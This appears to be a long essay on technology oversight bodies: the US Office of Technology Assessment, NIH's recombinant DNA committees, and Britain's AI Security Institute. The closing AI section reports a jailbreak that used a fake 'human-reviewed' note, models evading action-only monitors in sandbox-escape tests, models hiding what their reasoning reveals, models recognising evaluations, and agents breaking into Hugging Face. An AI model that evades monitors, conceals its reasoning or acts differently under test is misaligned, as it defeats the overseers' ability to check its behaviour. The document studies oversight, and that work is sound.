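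Opponents said publicly that OTA duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the bill in the House, praised its staff as "good, solid professionals" but said they could do the same job elsewhere. There was some overlap. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had looked at the Social Security computers before OTA did. But if other agencies had been doing the same work, they should have continued it after 1995, and the General Accounting Office did not publish its first technology assessment until November 2002.

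Critics also complained that reports arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Robert Walker, who chaired the House science committee after the Republican victory, said OTA had no feel for the "legislative rhythm". The complaint was often fair, although the National Academies, the scientific bodies that were supposed to take on some of OTA's work, regularly took longer. But neither slowness nor duplication explains why OTA closed when it did. A Senate subcommittee chairman had complained about duplication in 1979, and OTA lasted another 16 years.

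Resentment over missile defence is harder to assess, because few Republicans admitted to it publicly. The New Atlantis reports that many leading Republicans and their staff privately thought OTA too liberal to keep funding. Blair doubts that the missile reports were the main cause. Curt Weldon, the Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on military research, defended OTA, so if there was a grudge, not every Republican shared it.

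Budget symbolism best explains the timing. The new majority wanted to show that it would cut Congress's own budget first, and closing OTA let it claim to have abolished a whole agency. OTA was the easiest one to give up because few of the new members would miss it. The old grievances probably made the choice easier, but Republicans had held them for years without being able to act on them.

Some of OTA's work remained useful after it closed. When someone mailed anthrax to Congress in 2001, members sought out OTA's 1993 reports on weapons of mass destruction. A government that closes an agency set up to anticipate problems can keep its reports, but it loses the staff who know how to update them and could tell a committee what has changed since they were written.

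### Replacements and attempts at revival

The House committee that closed OTA expected other agencies and the National Academies to take over any essential work. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the Academies more at first, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level.

OTA's main successor is at the General Accounting Office, which was renamed the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in 2004. In 2001 Congress told it to try a single technology assessment, with a budget of up to $500,000, and it produced a report on using biometrics at the border. By April 2020 GAO had published 16 assessments, fewer than one a year, whereas OTA, once established, had published 20 to 30 reports a year. In 2019 GAO created a larger team, called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which was to grow from 49 staff to as many as 140. The team also audits federal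 science programmes and writes guides to estimating costs, so even at full size it would not be equivalent to OTA.

Blair thinks GAO's version lacks some of OTA's strengths, such as peer review and access to expert staff and outside advisers. But it may be safer from budget cutters, because they would get less attention for closing a team inside a large agency than for abolishing an office. Its position still depends on GAO's management and on Congress's yearly budget instructions. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026) proposed making the team permanent by law, but the commission was still looking for members of Congress to sponsor the draft.

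Attempts to bring back OTA or something like it have repeatedly failed. The House rejected one proposal by 252 votes to 115 in 2004, according to AIP's *House Rejects Rep. Holt Amendment to Establish OTA-Capability* (2004). Later votes were closer. Nextgov's *Congress Says It Doesn't Need a Tech Advisory Office* (2018) reported defeats by 236 to 191 in 2017 and, largely along party lines, by 217 to 195 in 2018. In 2019 the House approved $6 million for OTA, but the final budget left it out.

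That same year, a review that Congress had commissioned from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a new office to help Congress absorb technical advice. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, partly because Congress had declined to revive it for more than two decades. Takano (2024), a Democratic congressman who has led several of the revival attempts, told a House subcommittee that Congress had acted only on the advice to strengthen the existing agencies. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for $6 million to restart OTA, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025).

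The latest bill, which Takano introduced on 29 October 2026 with three other Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would create a Congressional Office of Technology. *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, 2026) presents it as a way to restore the expertise that Congress lost in 1995. The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists from universities and industry for up to a year (Will, 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*).

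The two-week deadline addresses the old complaint about slowness, and quick answers might also give ordinary members a reason to call. The Federation of American Scientists argues that OTA closed because too few members ever used it, and that a new office must build demand from the start. But quick answers would resemble the short briefings of Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology more than OTA's assessments, and the Congressional Research Service already answers members' questions quickly. OTA's staff could help with clean air legislation at short notice because they had already spent a long time studying it. An office that does only fast work and loses many of its experts after a year may struggle to build up such knowledge, and could again be accused of duplication.

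Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could revive the original OTA by funding it and appointing a board. The new bill specifies no funding. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

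## Conditions on research grants: the recombinant DNA committees

The Office of Technology Assessment depended on members of Congress choosing to use its reports. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had more power over the biologists it supervised in the 1970s, because federal agencies, mainly NIH and the National Science Foundation, paid for most recombinant DNA research. NIH attached safety rules to its grants, but Congress never passed a law requiring anyone to follow them.

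In most early recombinant DNA experiments, scientists put a gene from another species into bacteria, which copied it each time they divided. In 1970 Paul Berg, a biologist at Stanford University, proposed joining DNA from the monkey virus SV40 to a bacterial virus and putting the result into bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, feared that the bacteria might spread harmful genes and called Berg to talk him out of the experiment. Berg dropped it, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a federal bioethics commission.

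### From a pause to a set of rules

Berg later led a National Academy of Sciences committee on the hazards. In July 1974 its members published a letter asking scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until the dangers had been better assessed. They also asked NIH to appoint a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international conference. Nobody could force scientists to observe the pause, but Cook-Deegan knew of no violations.

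About 150 people attended the February 1975 conference at Asilomar, on the California coast. They recommended that most experiments go ahead, with safeguards matched to the estimated risk. Sixteen reporters came on the condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later sat on NIH's committee, admired the meeting but conceded that the invitation list was narrow. He wrote this in the foreword to the memoir of Donald Fredrickson, NIH's director at the time.

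NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met as soon as Asilomar ended and adopted the conference's draft statement as interim rules. It proposed full guidelines that December. Fredrickson opened them to public comment and issued the final version in the summer of 1976, two years after Berg's letter. Nobody had demonstrated any harm from the research, so the committee had to guess at the dangers when it ranked experiments by risk.

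### How an experiment was approved

Maxine Singer, one of the scientists behind Asilomar, explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977) that every permitted experiment needed two kinds of containment.

Physical containment had four levels. P1 meant the ordinary good practice of a hospital microbiology laboratory. P2 added equipment such as safety cabinets, and at P3 the whole laboratory drew air inwards to stop anything drifting out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves built into airtight cabinets.

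Biological containment meant using organisms that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most scientists worked with K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that does not usually settle in the human bowel. K-12 with an approved carrier for the new gene counted as EK1. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacteria or the carrier further and show in laboratory tests that the inserted DNA would almost never survive outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this.

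The guidelines then assigned levels based on the source of the foreign DNA. The table shows some of the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist inserted an unsorted mixture of an organism's DNA that might include an unknown harmful gene.

| Source of the DNA | Containment required in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
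| Plants, if harmless | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

DNA from primates had the strictest requirements because it might carry viruses that infect people. No EK3 bacteria existed in early 1977, so in practice this work needed one of the few P4 laboratories. A scientist who purified a fragment of bird DNA to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes, for example, could work one level lower, at P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. NIH prohibited some experiments, such as inserting the gene for botulinum toxin or releasing modified organisms into the environment.

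A scientist applying for a grant had to estimate the experiment's hazard and describe the containment. The university's own committee, later called an institutional biosafety committee, certified the laboratory. The panel that judged the application's scientific merit also checked the safety plan and could refer disagreements it couldn't settle to the national committee. New EK2 and EK3 systems needed certification from NIH's director, who acted on the national committee's advice.

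NIH acknowledged in the guidelines that the containment levels were guesses. Under the guidelines, it had to set containment high at first, lower it only when substantial new information justified it, and review the rules at least once a year.

### What the money could not reach

A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. If it took NIH money for recombinant DNA work, it had to apply the guidelines to all its research of that kind, whoever paid for it. Other federal funders adopted the same guidelines, but a company that took no federal money could ignore them.

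Congress tried to close this gap. In *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, reports that members introduced 16 bills in 1977 and that none reached the floor of either chamber. He blames disagreement over what the bills should contain. *Innovation in biosafety oversight*, an article about local committees, attributes the failure partly to the success of the guidelines. If that is right, a body without enforcement power made a law less likely. The lack of a law seems to have done little damage, but mainly because the research turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

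Some local governments acted instead. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for six months. It appointed a review board that included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed. Several other towns, along with New York State and Maryland, also made the guidelines mandatory.

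For companies elsewhere, NIH added a voluntary scheme in 1980. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their biosafety committees, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many companies were doing recombinant DNA work. Companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly also asked the national committee to review their plans for large-scale production, and NIH approved proposals for making human insulin and growth hormone. Fredrickson believed that these reviews had helped the companies by preventing delays in moving from the laboratory to the factory. But reviewing company plans also meant that the committee had to consider closing some of its meetings to protect trade secrets.

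### Three cases that tested the rules

In early 1977 two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat genes using a carrier that the national committee had approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. One of them had isolated the insulin gene, the first mammalian gene to be cloned. After the head of his laboratory spoke to NIH's deputy director, the researcher destroyed the bacteria. The public learned of the breach that September from a reporter at *Science*. NIH and the university investigated and took no further action. Cook-Deegan describes the original breach as inadvertent and notes that the uncertified carrier was safer than the certified ones. However, a federal judge in a later patent case cast doubt on how thorough the investigations had been.

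In the next case, an environmental group used a freedom of information request to discover that NIH had no safety agreement on file for Charles Thomas, a Harvard scientist who openly considered the dangers imaginary. His recombinant DNA grants were frozen for five months, a harsher outcome than in the previous case, before investigators concluded that his laboratory had followed the safety rules. NIH's office for this work admitted to being "desperately understaffed". Outsiders made the problem public in both cases, which suggests that NIH's own checks did not reliably find violations.

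Martin Cline's violation was deliberate and far more serious. Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), had developed ways of inserting genes into the blood-forming cells of mice. In May 1979 he asked a UCLA committee to review a plan to treat people with sickle cell disease. The committee had still not decided in July 1980, when he treated two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, for thalassemia, another inherited blood disorder. A hospital committee in Israel had approved his plan after asking whether it fell under NIH's guidelines. None of the proposals he submitted involved recombinant genes, but he used them. He later said they would make the treatment more likely to work without adding to the risk. UCLA's committee eventually rejected the sickle cell plan because it wanted more experiments in mice first.

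NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and placed conditions on the others. He needed advance approval from NIH for future research on patients and for recombinant DNA work that the guidelines covered. For three years, anyone reviewing his applications for such work, or for NIH money, received a report of the investigation. He also resigned as chair of his department. Cline appealed, and the government's Departmental Appeals Board upheld the decision to withhold the money in *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982). It held that the sanctions were reasonable even if nobody had been put in danger, because someone else's unreviewed experiment might be dangerous.

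The case shows that conditions on grants can affect research the grants did not fund. Cline lost NIH funding even though he had carried out the experiments abroad, using university money that did not come from the federal government. But he had also broken federal regulations on research with human subjects, which had the force of law, and Cook-Deegan considers that the more significant violation. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what the guidelines could have achieved alone. The punishment also came too late to protect the two patients.

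### Learning, or scientists loosening their own rules?

NIH issued the first major revision of its guidelines in December 1978, lowering the containment required for most experiments and exempting the least hazardous ones. NIH then amended the rules about every three months, usually to relax them further. By about 1982, local committees were doing most of the remaining oversight of laboratory work.

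There is good evidence that NIH was learning. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. NIH sent its proposed revision to more than 2,500 people and held a public hearing. Outsiders also gained influence as the rules loosened. The national committee grew from 14 members, all scientists, to 25, at least six of whom had to know about subjects such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Local committees had to include two people with no other tie to the institution. In 1983, after more than ten years of experiments in thousands of laboratories, Talbot reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard.

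The scientists also had reasons to want weaker rules regardless of the evidence. Strict containment slowed them down in a competitive field, and *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes tension between safety concerns and commercial aspirations from the early experiments onwards. NIH paid for the research and supervised it. The order of events also raises some suspicion. The national committee was already drafting its revisions in the spring of 1977, before the Falmouth workshop, and NIH did not finish its plan for a risk assessment programme until September 1979, nine months after the first major relaxation. In 1980 and 1981, some of Asilomar's organisers supported abolishing the committee and making the remaining rules voluntary.

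Learning better explains why the rules were relaxed. The evidence of low risk held up, governments in other countries relaxed their rules at about the same time, and Fredrickson refused to abolish the committee even when eminent scientists asked him to. Walters estimated that Asilomar and the committee had delayed the research by at most two or three years, and thought the caution had been reasonable given what anyone knew in 1975.

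However, the evidence supported the looser rules that the scientists already wanted. The episode therefore cannot show whether the committee would have tightened the rules after alarming results, which would have been a much harder test of its independence. It is also not strong evidence of capture, because an unbiased committee would probably have relaxed the rules too.

### Gene therapy and the death of Jesse Gelsinger

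The national committee had nearly finished its original task when a presidential commission suggested in 1982 that it might review gene therapy, in which doctors insert genes into patients to treat disease. The committee agreed, and a working group drew up more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer.

These reviews were public and could be demanding. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a researcher's memoir, describes how the committee split in 1988 over the first proposal to put a foreign gene into people. NIH's director wanted a unanimous decision, so the researchers supplied more data, and the committee approved the trial by 13 votes to none, with one abstention. A lawsuit by the activist Jeremy Rifkin then delayed the trial for several months. By the end of 1996 the committee had considered 149 proposals.

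NIH's hold over the field was weakening by then because more of the money came from elsewhere. In 1986 federal agencies spent $6.8 billion on health research and industry spent $6.2 billion. By 1995 the figures were $13.4 billion and $18.6 billion. The FDA, which had legal authority over gene therapy trials, had also built its own expertise. In July 1996 NIH proposed closing the committee and leaving approvals to the FDA, according to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). After objections, it kept a 15-member committee to discuss novel experiments and trial results in public, whereas the FDA reviewed applications in private.

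In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died days after receiving an experimental gene therapy at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers at institutions with NIH funding were supposed to report serious adverse events in gene therapy trials to NIH immediately, but many reports arrived only after his death. California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY* put the total at 691 serious adverse events, 652 of which NIH had not previously seen, so researchers had reported fewer than 6% properly. By February 2000 more than 4,000 patients had taken part in gene transfer studies, according to Steinbrook's textbook chapter on the case.

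The reports do not mean that gene therapy had harmed 652 people, since many of the patients were already seriously ill and many of the late reports did not explain the cause of death. But the committee could not look for patterns in events that nobody had told it about. At least six deaths had gone unreported, according to BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999). Some researchers and companies had also begun marking their reports confidential, which kept those reports from the committee because it worked in public.

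The threat of losing grants had not made researchers report events, probably because NIH was unlikely to find out about those they kept to themselves. Any sanction that relies on people reporting their own failures has this weakness. When members of the committee proposed new reporting standards, some of their colleagues resisted, according to Seachrist. The response at Pennsylvania drew on the FDA's stronger powers. The government suspended the university's gene therapy research in January 2000 after a critical FDA report (*Govt suspends U gene therapy research*, The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000).

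### Local committees that did not meet

NIH could require a university to have a local committee, but ensuring that the committee did any work was much harder. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of institutions for the minutes of their committees' meetings. Its report, *Mandate for Failure*, described committees that seldom or never met and institutions that withheld their minutes or blacked out much of the text.

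The guidelines told institutions to provide minutes on request, so any institution that refused broke the guidelines. The Sunshine Project was arguing for a position, however, and an institution that ignored its letters might still have had an active committee. Two community members offer little protection if their committee never meets, and neighbours cannot judge its work without reading the minutes.

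### The biosecurity board and bird flu

In the same year the US government created another advisory body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to consider research that terrorists or hostile states might misuse. Its best-known case began in 2011. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. In December the board advised the teams and the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the main findings without the details that would let others repeat the work. The advice was not binding, but the journals held the papers back.

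In March 2012 the board examined revised versions and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's, and both appeared in full. The board said the revised papers were clearer about the risks and that it had heard new evidence of the papers' value for tracking dangerous strains. One member, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been arranged to favour publication.

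Both accounts may be partly right. NIH had helped pay for the two studies and also ran the board's office, so it had an interest in showing that the research was worth doing. The board's bigger handicap was seeing the work only after the scientists had finished it, when all it could recommend was secrecy. The recombinant DNA committees reviewed experiments before they began and could ask for a safer design.

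### The end of the national committee and the rules since 2025

In April 2019 NIH stopped requiring researchers to submit gene therapy trials to it and ended the national committee's review of them. NIH (2019) argued that reporting to both NIH and the FDA was duplicative and was not required in other clinical research. NIH kept the local committees but turned the national one into a panel to advise on new biotechnologies in general. The FDA had taken over the national committee's main remaining task, reviewing trials, but did not discuss individual trials in public.

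NIH has since tried to make those committees more open. From June 2025 it required them to publish the minutes of future meetings. That September it began a wider overhaul, and in August 2026 it released a draft policy to replace the much-revised 1976 guidelines. The draft would cover all research with organisms or toxins that might endanger human health, including unmodified natural viruses. Institutions would have to post incident reports as well as minutes and keep them public for at least five years. A new national centre would analyse data on accidents and near misses. That could help with the problem Gelsinger's death exposed, provided laboratories report their accidents.

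Under the draft, an institution that breaks the policy could still lose its funding, while institutions that take no NIH money are only encouraged to follow it, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and NIH had planned to publish a final version in the autumn.

A separate policy from July 2026 ends federal funding for what the government calls dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or more contagious. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that its vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The policy does not yet apply to privately funded research, a gap that Congress failed to close in 1977. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that a working group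 of federal agencies will explore whether new laws or regulations should cover such research.

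## Testing by consent: the UK AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute can test an unreleased model only if the company that built it agrees. The National Institutes of Health could at least stop funding a university that broke its guidelines, but the institute has no such leverage because AI developers don't need its money.

### How a test runs

The formal agreements behind these tests are loose. Anthropic signed a memorandum of understanding with the British government in February 2025, and OpenAI signed one that July. Neither is legally binding. In each, the two sides promise to cooperate but leave open which version of a model the testers will get and for how long.

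Testers with the simplest kind of access, the kind a paying customer has, can send the model requests and see whether it refuses dangerous ones. But a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have given a harmful answer, so developers have sometimes supplied a version without the usual training to refuse. Testers can then measure the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had given the institute such versions, along with unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, to test whether people could misuse its products to make biological weapons.

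The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) lists the areas covered by the institute's first published exercise, in April 2024: cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and how well models could act on their own. The institute runs many such tests with Inspect, software it wrote and gives away. An Inspect test has a set of tasks, a procedure for having the model attempt them (sometimes with tools such as a command line) and a scorer that marks the results. To test safeguards, specialists also look for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and in April 2024 even basic ones worked.

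The developer largely controls the time available for testing, because it chooses the release date. When the British and American institutes published their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, they cautioned that they had worked over a limited period with finite resources. A short test can prove that a model can do something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that the model cannot, since another week or better tools might have changed the result.

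The testers then report to the developer in private. Narayan (2026), a technology minister, said in the parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the institute assesses safeguards and suggests mitigations. The developer decides whether to adopt them. Some results later appear on the institute's website or in the documents developers publish with a new model, usually without details that would help an attacker.

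### Staff, money and place in government

In June 2023 the government's technology department employed one AI researcher. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and by 2025 it had over 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that it recruited them despite paying less than the private sector. Its first chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, called it a startup inside the government. The institute also opened an office in San Francisco, close to several of the companies whose models it tests.

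In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office announced that the latest budget had provided another £500 million. That money has to cover testing frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is hard to tell how much the institute will get.

The institute is a research organisation inside a government department, which helps its work on weapons and cyberattacks. Its early advisory board included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser, alongside the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its position also makes the government its client, and Parliament can find it hard to reach. On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in a letter to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that MPs had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost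 two months for confirmation. The Office of Technology Assessment worked for congressional committees, so it could not have treated a committee chair that way for long.

### From the Bletchley promise to Mythos

The institute's access stems from the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, where 11 countries and several leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to work together on safety testing.

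By the following May, MPs were worried that companies were not keeping it. A report by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, published on 28 May 2024, praised the institute's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" about access, according to Research Professional News. The committee was relying on Politico stories that the institute had been unable to test some models before release, according to Computer Weekly. It had not itself established which developers had refused. It also wanted to know whether the institute had ever asked a developer to make safety changes, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*.

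The institute gave a more positive account that same month. It had tested one unnamed frontier model before release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies. Both accounts could be true, since one test and some promising conversations would still leave most new models untested.

MPs wanted the next government to publicly name any developer that did not submit its models, a penalty that needed no new law, according to Wired-Gov. But a developer that has been named may be less willing to share its next model, so an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to keep quiet about refusals. The incoming Labour government instead promised to give the institute a basis in statute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, but Parliament had still not done so by late 2026.

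Access improved anyway, and by April 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, though that total includes models that were already public. Its most prominent test, that same month, was of Anthropic's new model, Mythos. Anthropic had announced that Mythos could find security flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and had held it back from general release. Wiggin's *Government publishes open letter to businesses* lists the institute among the few organisations that received the model.

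This was voluntary testing at its best. A government had early warning of what a plausibly dangerous model could do while few people could use it. But the developer had decided for its own reasons to be cautious, so the result is weak evidence of how a developer would behave if it were eager to release a model and feared what the testers might find.

In a letter of 4 September published by UK Parliament, some MPs asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents. By then, the institute was also having trouble with access for a separate reason.

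### The dispute of September 2026

The US government had interfered with foreign access to American models before. In June the Commerce Department cited unspecified national security concerns when it ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. British MPs took the restrictions as a warning about relying on allies for important technology, Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access 'at a whim'* reported.

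In early September the Financial Times revealed that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, raised the report with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Anthropic had said that only certain American organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to admit more partners at home and abroad.

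On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the British institute. Politico explained on 24 September that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them.

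The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates American cybersecurity policy from the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that, according to a senior official, the administration made the request to be sure that American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The official also described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed Politico's story the next day.

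Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already held back Mythos 5.1, and its announcement suggests that the US government had a say in who could use that model. Nothing public proves, however, that the White House asked for the British institute to be excluded at that stage. OpenAI declined to comment, and the press coverage did not establish that it had turned the testers away.

Washington dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph story of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The widely used figure of 17 days for the interruption matches the gap between Politico's story and the Telegraph's, but the interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 by early September. Developers also may not have shared models as soon as they were permitted to. Better evidence that access returned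 came in December, when the institute published results from a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

Nobody gave an official reason for the change. The Straits Times treated it as part of a softer line on AI safety, and two days earlier President Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. But American agencies may have finished reviewing the September models, or British ministers may have complained in private. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be unwise to credit the change to the institute's influence.

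The loss mattered more for Mythos 5.1 than for Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 was on sale, so the institute could still test it as any customer could, though later and without special access. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which was restricted to American organisations. Mythos 5.1 also belonged to the family of models whose hacking abilities had alarmed ministers in April.

The episode also suggests that fear of compulsion makes companies cooperate only when the government asking for access is the one they fear most. Anthropic and OpenAI had far more to lose in Washington than in London. A British law might not have changed this because, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out, most leading developers are based in the United States and China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

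### What the tests have found

The institute's most immediate product is the list of flaws it gives developers. The companies' own accounts offer some evidence that they act on these lists. In September 2025 Anthropic described what the British and American institutes had found when they attacked an early version of its safeguards. A request could get past the filters if it included a false note claiming that a human had already reviewed it, and Anthropic fixed this weakness. In response to a more sophisticated jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of patching them. OpenAI said that the British testers had sent it more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering changes.

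These cases connect findings to decisions, but the companies chose which ones to describe and had an interest in looking cooperative. Outsiders cannot tell how many warnings the companies ignored.

The institute released Inspect, its testing software, in May 2024. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it, including some in the United States. A shared tool lets one group repeat another's test without rebuilding it. It also makes the institute less dependent on any single developer. During the September dispute, for example, anyone with access to a model could still have used Inspect to test it.

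The institute also uses its tests to track the whole field, and it published the results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025. Models succeeded at about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. There were also signs that safeguards had improved. Testers needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours in another released six months later. They still found a jailbreak in every system they tested. Trends like these help ministers judge how much time they have, but it is difficult to name a particular decision based on them.

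The institute gave Mythos a series of hacking challenges and a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. Mythos was the first model to finish the whole attack, doing so in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that Mythos could break into a well-protected company.

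Two ministers almost at once cited the institute's judgment that Mythos was much better at attacking computers than any model it had tested before. In *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, Kendall and Jarvis (2026) also told company leaders on 15 April that models were becoming able to do work that had previously required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the head of the National Cyber Security Centre wrote to the Financial Times on the same theme.

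So the finding changed what the government told businesses. It did not determine whether Anthropic released Mythos, because the company had already restricted it. Ministers might have written a similar letter based on Anthropic's announcement alone, but the institute's confirmation probably made the warning easier to believe, because the institute wasn't selling the model.

### Models that are harder to watch

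A report the institute published in December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, is less reassuring about the institute's own methods. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people who supervise them read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they have become better at following instructions to control what their reasoning reveals.

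In one set of tests, the researchers told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments meant to contain a program. Recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Since the models were following instructions, the tests measured their ability to escape, not their inclination to do so. The institute concluded that other ways of monitoring cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers are losing a safeguard before they have a full substitute.

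The report is only days old, so no decision by a developer can yet be attributed to it. The trend it describes also affects testing. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave as intended. If a model can recognise a test, good behaviour in it is weaker evidence of how the model will behave afterwards.

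The Ada Lovelace Institute had made a more general version of this objection in its 2024 study *Under the radar?*. The institute reviewed the research on evaluations and interviewed 16 experts, some of them from AI companies. It warned that a model's performance in a laboratory may not predict its effects in real use. It also noted that a model may have seen the test questions during training, and that there were no agreed standards for attacks by human testers. It concluded that evaluations were useful but could not establish that a product was safe.

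Some of this criticism is now weaker. Developers have since given the institute versions of their models without safeguards, which makes it easier to separate what a model can do from what its safeguards stop it from doing. A simulated 32-step attack is also closer to a real intrusion than a list of questions, and harder to pass by memorising answers. But the central objection in 2024, that the tests were artificial, has become stronger, because by 2026 models could often recognise an artificial test. The organisation's demand for legislation to back up the testing also remains unmet.

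### A private evaluator with the same problem

Consent also limits what private testers can tell the public. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that November, after Anthropic gave it internal data. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the increase.

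Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a reasonable concern, since a guide to faster AI research might well make the race more dangerous. But the same reason could also be used to hide something embarrassing. Readers of the published version can't tell which is the case, so they have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

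METR did not behave like a captured organisation, though. It disclosed that the redactions had removed much of its best evidence, and it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November, five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic announced that it had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the timing alone does not establish that.

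METR, a private group, obtained enough internal data to make its own estimate of how fast a leading company was accelerating. Three weeks later, the British institute wrote to the prime minister about the same subject, but its figures for AI's share of the companies' research came from the companies. Unlike METR, the institute reports to a government, so its officials can pass sensitive evidence to ministers without publishing it, provided the developer has let them see it.

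### The letter of 29 November 2026

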